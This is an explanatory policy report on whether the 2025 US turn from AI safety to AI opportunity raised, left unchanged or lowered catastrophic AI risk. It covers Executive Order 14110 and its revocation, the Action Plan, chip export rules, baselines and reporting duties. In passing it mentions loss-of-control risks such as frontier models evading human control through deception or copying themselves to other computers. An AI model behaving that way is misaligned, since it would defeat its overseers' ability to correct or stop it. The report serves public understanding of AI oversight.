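# Did the 2025 shift from AI safety to AI opportunity change the course of catastrophic AI risk?

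## The 2025 change in AI policy and the question it raises

In January 2025 the United States government went from presenting artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a matter of safety, as it had under President Joe Biden, to presenting it as a matter of growth, adoption and competition with other countries, above all China, under President Donald Trump. Several other governments made a smaller shift in the same direction. In this report, the *opportunity turn* means this overall shift. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether the turn made one more likely. The question became more complicated in June 2026, when the Trump administration, which had promised to remove obstacles for developers, began to restrict the release of particular models.

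The dispute concerns a small number of *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Their makers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called *frontier developers*. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets them by running huge quantities of data through the model on specialised chips, which takes a great deal of *compute*, the processing power needed to train and run a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A developer that keeps them on its own servers and sells access can watch for abuse and withdraw the product. A developer that releases an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify, gives up that control because nobody can recall the copies.

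*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control. Much of the worry is about misuse. A model that can guide a biologist through a difficult procedure might also guide someone who wants to release a pathogen, and a model that finds security flaws in software can help attackers as well as the software's owner. American officials have taken this risk seriously under both presidents. The Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, reproduced as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the areas where the most powerful systems may soon create new dangers.

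A different fear is loss of control, in which a capable system pursues ends its developers did not intend and they cannot correct it or shut it down. People fear this partly because so little is understood about what happens inside these models. The Action Plan acknowledges that engineers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". Another fear is conflict between states. A government that expects AI to decide the military balance might rush an untested system into service, or attack a rival's facilities before the rival pulls ahead.

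Private companies build American frontier models, so government policy mostly affects these dangers indirectly. Officials can have a model checked for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before the public can use it (*pre-release testing*). They can secure this testing through a *binding rule*, which is a legal duty backed by a penalty, or through a voluntary commitment. They can also employ people who would know how to respond to an alarming test result. Permits and public money affect how fast companies build, and export rules affect which countries get the chips. These measures do not all affect risk in the same direction, and a single measure can reduce some risks while increasing others. For example, a rule that slows American companies might allow more time for safety work but shrink their lead over Chinese competitors.

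### Safety first, 2023 and 2024

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (*the 2023 order*). An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) opens by stating that AI holds "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and it lists perils ranging from fraud and lost jobs to threats to national security. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) notes that the 2023 order also placed reporting requirements on large AI developers.

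Two days after Biden signed, the United Kingdom opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and a second summit followed in Seoul in May 2024. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Bletchley declaration had 29 signatories and the Seoul one had 11, and a number of companies also signed a commitment on frontier safety in Seoul. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests models. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The two institutes tested a model together before its release, and the US government hosted the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. All of this depended heavily on goodwill. The American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early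 access to their major models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that such agreements did not include every frontier developer and did not provide for publishing the results.

### The sequence of events

- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes the 2023 order on the first day of the new term.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs a replacement, Executive Order 14179.
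- 10–11 February 2025: At a summit in Paris, 61 countries and regional blocs sign a declaration on AI; the United States and the United Kingdom refuse.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, two days before companies had to comply.
- 3 June 2025: The Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
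- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that approved customers in China may buy the H200, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia; the formal rule follows on 13 January 2026.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order aimed at overriding state AI laws.
- June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release, and the administration restricts the release of models by Anthropic and OpenAI.

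### The replacement order and its stated aims

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, in a batch of cancellations that appears in the Federal Register as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He signed the replacement order on 23 January, and the White House credited that order with the revocation in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). The distinction matters because the revocation ended the 2023 order itself, while the replacement dealt with what agencies had done under it.

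Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025), is little more than a page long. In it, Trump declared it the policy of the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and called for AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and "safe" appears only once, in the title of an earlier order that Trump had just revoked.

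The order gave Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to produce an action plan. They also had to review all agency actions taken under the 2023 order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed, and to grant any available exemptions until the changes were made. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI.

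The order made American leadership the criterion for reviewing the Biden measures, but put no new duty on AI companies. A testing programme could survive if officials regarded it as serving national security, or fall if they regarded it as red tape. The day after Trump signed, the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* noted that the order left the future of the AI Safety Institute open. How much protection the country lost therefore depended on what officials did next.

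The White House also changed its description of what it was removing. In the January fact sheet, it said Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control". Six months later, in the AGORA text of the Action Plan, it said only that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The second description is much weaker. Companies may well plan around rules they expect, but a regime that did not yet exist could not have done much to restrain them or to protect the public.

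### What followed in Washington

The Action Plan opens with deregulation. It recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related funding, and encourage open-weight models. Later, it also recommends evaluating frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with developers, recruiting leading AI researchers into government, and starting a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems under the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. These were recommendations, and the plan did not itself fund them, but they show that the administration's policy still addressed the dangers of AI.

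Chip policy was similarly mixed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by relegating them to a second tier. The rule would also have brought the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Yet on the day it dropped the rule, the bureau issued guidance on stopping the diversion of American chips and warned of the consequences of allowing their use to train Chinese models. The H200 decision came seven months later. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) argues that sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology.

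This report uses *US testing centre* for a body that has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The duties set out in the same statement were less of a break. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that an advocacy group called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

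IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that Trump announced at the end of September 2026 that artificial intelligence would officially be renamed "superintelligence". Lawler's *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026) attributes the new name to an effort to change the public story about the technology. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, on NIST's page of the same name, matches the June 2025 version almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

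The change seems to have gone beyond names. The centre's list of example risks omits loss of control, though the list begins with "such as" and so may not be complete. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, towards AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. If so, the change may have affected some catastrophic risks more than others.

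### Other governments

Other governments did not simply follow the United States. CSIS reports that Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration partly because it found the text too weak on national security. The United States, by contrast, reportedly objected to the declaration's multilateralism and its references to diversity and the environment. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but kept it running. France had designed the summit around investment and optimism. China signed the declaration and announced a counterpart to the Western safety institutes.

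The European Union already had a binding law, the AI Act, and in late 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would delay parts of it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* treats this proposal as part of the same retreat as Trump's. The direction was similar, but delaying parts of a law leaves more in place than cancelling an executive order does, and the United States had no comparable federal law to delay.

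### The three readings

US policy also shifted back and forth. The 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence. Yet *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) reports that within weeks OpenAI was limiting its GPT-5.6 models to partners vetted by the government. Three months after that, Trump still backed self-regulation by the industry, IANS reported. Any assessment of the 2025 shift has to cover both the retreat from oversight and this partial return to it.

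On the *raised-risk reading*, the shift made catastrophe more likely by removing oversight and speeding up a race. On the *little-changed reading*, it changed language and paperwork but had little effect on the risk, because there had never been binding federal rules on frontier models, and companies' safety practices, state laws and testing continued. On the *lowered-risk reading*, it made catastrophe less likely, for instance by preserving an American lead or avoiding premature rules.

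## What it would mean for a policy to change the course of risk

The claim that the opportunity turn raised or lowered catastrophic AI risk can mean several things, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions. The *level* of risk is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, and the *risk trajectory* is how that chance changes over time. A policy's effect on either is the difference between what happened and the *counterfactual baseline*, which is what would have happened without the policy. Risk could therefore have risen every year since 2025 without the turn being to blame, if it would have risen just as fast had Biden's policies continued. The turn could also have done harm even though risk fell, if risk would otherwise have fallen further.

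### Adding up yearly risks

Let h_t be the chance of a catastrophe in year t, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through that year is 1 − h_t, and the chance of getting through T years is the product of all T of these numbers. The remainder is the cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at some point during the T years:

cumulative risk = 1 − ∏(1 − h_t)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying together the terms for every year from 1 to T. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the same formula, with an equal risk in every period, in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Thorstad argues that people alive today can affect the risk in nearby periods much more than the risk in distant ones. His paper covers human extinction over centuries, but the point also holds for a presidency, since claims about its effects are easier to defend over ten years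 than over a thousand.

Nobody knows the real values of h_t, so these figures are only illustrative. At 1% a year for ten years, the cumulative risk is 9.6%. If a policy doubles the risk to 2% for one year and the risk then returns to 1%, the total is 10.5%. If the policy instead raises the risk to 1.5% for all ten years, the total is 14.0%. The lasting rise adds almost five times as much cumulative risk as the one-year doubling, although the annual risk never reaches 2%.

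Whether the shift changed the course of risk depends largely on whether its effects are reversible. About 17 months passed between the revocation of the 2023 executive order and the first federal restrictions on model releases. If the country only lost some reports from developers during that time, the damage looks temporary, like a single bad year. But other effects could outlast the policy. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and experts who have left the government may not come back. Even a temporary gap in oversight matters more if it comes when models are especially dangerous.

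Faster progress brings those later, riskier years forward. Suppose the next five years each carry a 1% risk and the following five, with more capable models, each carry 3%. The total over ten years is 18.3%. If faster progress starts the riskier period a year early, four years carry 1% and six carry 3%, and the total rises to 20.0%. But if faster progress also brings forward whatever eventually makes the technology safe, the riskier period might still last only five years, with no risk in the tenth. The total would then be 17.5%, lower than the original 18.3%.

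*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models how the speed of technological progress affects risks to human survival over the whole future. In its simplest model, the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then cannot increase the total risk, because it shortens the time people spend at each dangerous stage. This result assumes that every technology relevant to the risk speeds up together. In another example, protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival can drop to zero. The abstract of a later version (2025) still concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. Applied to the 2025 shift to AI opportunity, these results support faster progress only if work on safety keeps up.

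The effect of slowing down also depends on where the danger comes from. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which grows each month, from the danger of moving to the next level of capability. Slower development means more months at each level and does not by itself change the danger of each step, but it gives researchers more time to learn how to make later models safe. The model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes the same two effects, and which one is larger depends on how dangerous the AI models are and how productive safety research is. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed in Gan's scenario is an assumption based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting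 group.

A race could make each step more dangerous. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a blog post on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quotes the condition for this, which is that the danger must rise more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. This would happen if, for example, companies that released models twice as often also tested each one less carefully.

### Three baselines

Governments have to choose a baseline whenever they estimate the effect of a regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, defines the baseline as the best assessment of how the world would evolve without the regulation. It warns that the choice can have "a profound influence on the results". At least three baselines are possible for the opportunity turn.

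One baseline is the set of rules in force in January 2025. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*, the 2023 order used the Defense Production Act to compel companies to share safety test results for models above a certain threshold. The public knew little about how this worked in practice. Companies could also let the US testing centre examine their models, but this was voluntary. Against this baseline, the 2025 shift removed a duty to inform the government, so its effect on risk depends on what officials would have done with the information.

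A second baseline adds the rules then in draft. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reported that the revocation halted proposed rulemaking as well as the reporting requirement. The AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports also belongs in this baseline because the Commerce Department withdrew it before companies had to comply. Under the EPA's older guidelines (2010), analysts should include a coming rule in the baseline if it is certain to arrive, for instance because Congress has ordered it. If a rule is only under consideration and would make a large difference, they may need to run the comparison with and without it. The guidelines also allow the comparison to start before a rule takes effect if people are already acting in anticipation. Trump had promised during the campaign to cancel the 2023 order, so companies could have begun to give it less weight before January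 2025.

The third baseline includes the rules that a safety-minded government might have made later. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, told the journalist Ezra Klein that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after Biden left office, and that the next team would have to decide how to regulate it. *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* excerpts the interview; AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Klein said that everything in the Biden years had been voluntary except the request for safety data. Buchanan offered no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028, and argued that one could expect powerful AI soon without having such a plan.

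The choice between these baselines can determine the conclusion before anyone looks at the evidence. In the table below, again illustrative, the actual risk after the turn is always 1.5% a year, or 14.0% over ten years, and only the assumption about the alternative changes.

| What would have happened without the turn | Yearly risk | Ten-year risk | Effect of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules in force continue but do little | 1.5% | 14.0% | None |
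| The government completes the draft rules, which help somewhat | 1.3% | 12.3% | Small rise |
| A later government makes good rules | 1.0% | 9.6% | Large rise |
| A later government makes harmful rules | 1.8% | 16.6% | Fall |

The rules in force are the easiest baseline to document, but they would probably have changed even without the shift to AI opportunity. Models improved a great deal in 2025 and 2026, and even an administration hostile to regulation ended up restricting some of them. A safety-minded government would very likely have acted too, but we can only guess what it would have done and whether Congress would have gone along. It is therefore sensible to state which baseline a conclusion depends on, and to have more confidence in conclusions that hold for more than one.

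### The case that the turn raised risk

The raised-risk reading rests on the following argument:

1. In January 2025 the federal government had checks on frontier developers, or was on its way to having them, and these checks made a catastrophe less likely.
2. The turn removed the checks or prevented the government from building them.
3. Companies' own policies, state laws and foreign laws do not fill the gap.
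4. The turn also sped up development or intensified competition by more than it sped up work on safety.
5. Therefore the cumulative risk is higher than it would have been.

Premises 1 to 3, which concern oversight, and premise 4, which concerns speed, support the conclusion independently. The first three could be true even if the turn did not make anyone build faster, and the fourth could be true even if the lost oversight was worthless.

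Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who heads a University of Cambridge research institute on the risks of emerging technologies, made an argument that follows the first route in a February 2025 interview with the news site Context. He worried that the administration's opposition to regulation would encourage leading American companies to stop developing *safety frameworks*, the published policies in which they say which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. He also thought that having fewer AI safety researchers could make it easier for criminals or hostile countries to exploit weak safeguards. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official now at Brown University, similarly expected the revocation to embolden companies to pause safety measures. He told IAPP that the industry had long said it could adopt good practices voluntarily, and that the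 country was now running "a live experiment" on that claim.

Other advocates are more concerned about rules that the government will now never make. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) discusses the White House's March 2026 legislative framework, which asks Congress to override state regulation of frontier development and not to create a new federal AI regulator. According to the centre, this would leave nobody in charge of setting mandatory safeguards against risks such as models helping to make bioweapons or behaving uncontrollably, and companies could drop their voluntary standards whenever they liked. This argument depends on the third baseline, so it can succeed even if the 2023 order itself did very little.

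*We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the Paris summit of February 2025 a setback for managing AI risk worldwide and says that an international investment race was likely to heighten the danger. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* cited the revocation as a sign that the administration was putting innovation ahead of safety. The Bulletin moved its clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. But the clock also reflects nuclear weapons, climate change and other dangers, so the change does not measure the effect of the shift from AI safety to AI opportunity.

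### The case that it changed little

The little-changed reading can be put as follows:

1. Before the turn, federal law placed hardly any binding limits on which frontier models companies could build or release.
2. Agencies had completed most of the work that the 2023 order required, and the revocation did not undo it.
3. Other protections, such as company practices, testing and state laws, did not depend on the order and continued.
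4. Companies and investors would have developed AI at about the same pace anyway.
5. Therefore the risk is close to what it would have been.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, told the Inquirer in January 2025 that the work of Biden's AI order was "completed, whether or not it's rescinded", because agencies had written their reports and anyone could use them. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, stressed continuity, telling IAPP that much of the order resembled AI orders from Trump's first term. Kerry also did not expect the new administration to want advanced models to reach hostile countries.

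Ryan Carrier, executive director of ForHumanity, a non-profit that works on AI risks, told Context that systems causing serious harm "cannot survive, regardless of governmental policy or legislation", because the people affected would not put up with them. His argument is plausible for harms that recur and that customers notice, but much less reassuring about catastrophes, because the first one might be irreversible.

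Givens, Kerry and Carrier all spoke within weeks of the revocation, before the Action Plan, the H200 decision and the attempt to override state laws. Their arguments are strongest against the claim that cancelling the 2023 order was itself a disaster. They apply less to rules that might have come later, because the absence of binding rules in 2024 does not show that there would have been none in 2026.

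### The case that it lowered risk

There are two main arguments for the lowered-risk reading. One concerns the American lead over China:

1. A catastrophe is less likely if American companies stay well ahead than if Chinese companies catch up.
2. Continuing the safety-first course would have slowed American companies enough to shrink their lead.
3. The turn avoided this.
4. The benefit outweighs any loss of oversight.

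Members and allies of the administration have mostly argued for the second premise. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that his subject was "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" (transcript in Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He also said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in The Spectator, *Read*). But he added that this did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window" (The Daily Signal, *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

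In Fox Business' 2026 article *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, estimates the US lead over China at six to nine months and warns that an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI could make the US lose the race. Neither Vance nor Sacks showed in these remarks that a longer lead makes a catastrophe less likely. It may well help if the leading companies spend the extra months on safety work, but it may not if they feel they must use every month to stay ahead.

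Sacks has also made an argument about the concentration of power. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports a post in which he said that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and praised the vigorous competition between five American companies. If no single model dominates, no single company or system can easily seize control. But the same competition could raise another risk by encouraging companies to cut corners on safety.

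The second argument for the lowered-risk reading is about premature regulation:

1. Nobody yet understands advanced AI well enough to write ambitious rules for it.
2. Rules are hard to remove once companies and institutions have grown up around them.
3. Bad early rules could therefore leave society less able to deal with the real dangers.
4. Without the turn, the United States would probably have adopted such rules.

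Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Action Plan, defended the first three premises in an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025. He feared that regulators might focus on AI systems escaping control when the real problem was the concentration of power, or might write rules that harmed open-weight models, which could help spread power. But he took AI-assisted bioweapons seriously and expected some form of superintelligence within 20 years.

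Ball still supported some regulation. Ball opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier models, but supported its 2025 successor, SB 53, after seeing what new models could do, and regarded transparency requirements and whistleblower protections as useful in almost any future. The reporting duty in the 2023 order was at least similar to the transparency Ball favours, so the argument against premature rules is a weak reason to end it. Ball did not claim that the shift as a whole had reduced the risk of catastrophe.

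### Where the arguments are compatible

Givens and the NYU Stern Center can both be right. The revocation may have removed little of value in January 2025, while the policy that followed kept the government from making rules that would have mattered later. The first claim is relative to the rules then in force, and the second is relative to rules that might have followed. Ball and the NYU Stern Center both assume that a different government would have regulated frontier AI significantly, but they disagree about whether its rules would have been any good.

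The effects could also differ between kinds of catastrophe and over time. The shift might have increased the risk of losing control of an AI system while reducing the risk that China gains a decisive military advantage. Or it might have raised risk in 2025 without changing it much after the government resumed some control in 2026. Different conclusions about the shift's effect contradict each other only when they concern total risk, over the same period and against the same baseline.

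### The attribution problem

Even with an agreed baseline, it is difficult to tell which changes the opportunity turn caused. The EPA's 2024 guidelines describe assessing a past regulation by comparing the regulated companies with similar unregulated ones, or by comparing the years before and after it. Neither method works well here. All the American frontier developers came under the same federal policy at the same time, and Chinese developers differ from them in too many other ways to serve as a control group. A comparison of 2024 with 2026 would also pick up the many other changes in AI during those years.

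Commercial rivalry is one such influence. Context reported that Google revised its AI principles in February 2025, removing a promise not to design AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. The timing fits the shift from safety to opportunity, but a company competing for customers, including military ones, might have done this under any president. Rivalry could also explain shorter testing periods and faster releases just as well as the policy shift could.

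The release of DeepSeek's R1 could also explain a good deal of what happened after Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, such as greater anxiety about China, more enthusiasm for American open-weight models and pressure on companies to release their own models sooner. Kamala Harris would have faced the same pressures if she had become president. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 as an open-weight model on 20 January 2025, the same day as the revocation. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a much lower price, and a week later Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% in a day. The release doesn't explain the revocation itself, which Trump had promised months earlier.

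More capable models can do more damage under any policy, so an increase in dangerous incidents after January 2025 would not by itself show that the turn caused it. More capable models also give governments more reason to intervene, so the growth in capabilities could have produced both higher risk and the return of federal controls in 2026.

Some of the investment boom also belongs in the baseline, because governments with very different attitudes to AI safety were all encouraging construction. Campos and Touzet list spending plans from early 2025 of $500 billion for Stargate (the data centre project led by OpenAI), $112 billion in France and $137 billion from the Bank of China. Biden signed an order to speed up the building of data centres a week before leaving office, and the Inquirer reported that Trump said he would keep it. But the turn may have strengthened the boom by persuading investors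 that regulation would not get in the way, in which case it was one of several causes acting together.

The lowered-risk reading faces the same difficulty. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks argued against regulation by pointing to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that beat leading American ones on several benchmarks. But Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, about 18 months after the turn towards lighter regulation and only weeks after the government began restricting releases. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, agrees that China is closing the gap but denies that American regulation is the reason. If Chinese companies were catching up even while American regulation was light, their progress is weak evidence that lighter regulation protected the American lead.

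## What revoking the 2023 order removed

The view that the shift raised catastrophic risk assumes that in January 2025 the federal government had checks on frontier developers, or would soon have had them. The 2023 order is the first place to look for such checks, since it was the Biden administration's main instrument on AI. But the order mostly instructed federal agencies to write guidelines, reports and draft rules by set deadlines, so what its revocation on 20 January 2025 removed depends on how much of this work the agencies had done.

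| Measure | State on 20 January 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of frontier developers (section 4.2) | In force: one mandatory round in January 2024 | The instruction to collect reports ended |
| Quarterly reports from developers (section 4.2) | Proposed | The proposal froze |
| Reports on foreign cloud customers (section 4.2) | Proposed | The proposal froze |
| Guidance on generative AI risks (section 4.1) | Completed | It stayed available |
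| National security memorandum (section 4.8) | Completed | It stood, subject to review |
| DNA synthesis screening (section 4.4) | Issued, with the first deadline three months away | Its standing became doubtful |
| The US testing centre | Independent of the order | It continued |

### The duty to report

Under Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023), the Commerce Secretary had to require information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards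 against such uses.

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so the order used compute as a stand-in for danger. Until the Commerce Department set its own test, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

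The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to study whether American industry can supply the national defence. In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department said that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the models, how reliable they were and how well the companies protected them from theft. The department also wanted to find out whether it should stimulate the models' development, an aim that would have fitted Trump's policy. Some Republicans in Congress nevertheless considered the reporting requirement a flawed use of the Act, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group ARI.

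On 26 January 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. This was as close as the order came to a binding rule on frontier developers. The bureau collected answers, but they were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much officials learned from them.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed to make the reporting regular. Every quarter, a company would have to give notice of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and any large cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover four topics:

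- training plans, and the protection of the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous capabilities, and what the company had done in response;
- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security.

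The burden was light. The bureau estimated that the rule would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The threshold for models was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use" at the time, so the rule applied mostly to future models and would have mattered more in 2026 than in 2024. It also left out biological models, which the bureau intended to cover in a separate survey.

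The Biden administration never published a final version of the rule. When Trump took office, he froze pending regulations, as new presidents generally do, and revoking the 2023 order removed the instruction to issue this one.

### What the reports could have done

Officials would have had up to six months' notice of the largest training runs. They would have known whether a company could keep its weights from a foreign intelligence service, and whether its own testers had found that a model could exploit software flaws, copy itself to other computers or help someone make a biological weapon. Health and cybersecurity agencies could have used such findings to prepare, and the US testing centre to decide which models to ask for.

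However, the proposal contained no approval step and gave the bureau no power to stop anything, so a company could report an alarming result and still release the model. Officials might not even see the result before the release. For example, a company could have given notice of a training run on 15 April, answered the bureau's questions in May, tested the finished model in June and released it at the end of the month. Its next notice would not have been due until 15 July, and the test results might not have reached the bureau until August.

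A company that tested carelessly would also have had little to report. Under the order, companies were to report the results of tests done under NIST guidance and, until NIST wrote that guidance, the results of any relevant tests they had run. Reporting might have shamed a careless company into testing more, but confidential reports bring less of that pressure than public ones.

So officials would have needed some other power to act on the reports. The restrictions of June 2026 show that officials could intervene without the 2023 order once a model worried them, though regular reports might have worried them sooner.

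The revocation also left the bureau's power to ask for reports in place, because that power came from authority that a 2012 order had passed to the Commerce Department. The revocation removed a standing instruction to use that authority. This makes the loss easier to reverse, but it also means that the lack of reports after January 2025 was a choice the administration could have reconsidered at any time.

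### Foreign customers of American data centres

Foreign companies can use American chips without importing them, by renting them over the internet from a cloud provider. The 2023 order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with the potential to help in cyberattacks, and to identify the customer and the training run. Until the department chose another test, the trigger was again 10²⁶ operations, on a cluster above the size threshold.

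The plan also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services. Providers would have had to make sure that resellers checked their customers' identities, and to cut off any reseller that did not pass on the same information. This penalty made the cloud rule tougher on failures to report than the rule for American developers. A foreign customer that had been properly reported could still have finished its training run.

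The department proposed the rule in January 2024, but ARI notes that the Biden administration left office without finishing it. The freeze also applied to it. The rule relied on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity rather than the Defense Production Act. Its legal basis included an order on cloud customers that Trump himself had signed in January 2021, so the loss is hard to attribute to a principled objection to such checks. The loss mattered more for knowledge of foreign AI development, especially in China, than for oversight of American companies.

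### What the revocation left standing

ARI concluded in the first week of Trump's term that the repeal had limited immediate impact. Its clearest example was the US testing centre. The Commerce Department had created the centre under powers it already had, though many people thought it was part of Biden's order because the department announced it the day after he signed the order. The revocation did not close the centre or cancel its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were easy to continue because they were voluntary.

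Completed guidance also remained available. NIST had published a companion to its AI risk management framework for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. The guidance was voluntary, and developers could keep using it after January 2025.

The order had also called for a national security memorandum on how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI and respond to its use by adversaries. The memorandum was a separate document, so revoking the order did not revoke it. At the end of January 2025, ARI listed it as still in effect, although Trump's replacement order made it subject to review and much of its guidance relied on the testing centre.

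The evidence so far favours the view that the shift changed little, but the order also contained the beginnings of stronger rules. It directed officials to work towards making AI security guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It also called for a report from the Homeland Security Secretary on AI and weapons of mass destruction, with recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of the models concerned. Those recommendations could include compulsory safety evaluations. For open-weight models, the order called for a public consultation and a report with regulatory recommendations.

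In the nearly 15 months it was in force, the order did not limit what developers could release. Revoking it removed only one existing rule, a modest reporting duty. The loss was larger only if the order's recommendations would have led to more rules.

### DNA synthesis, the hardest case

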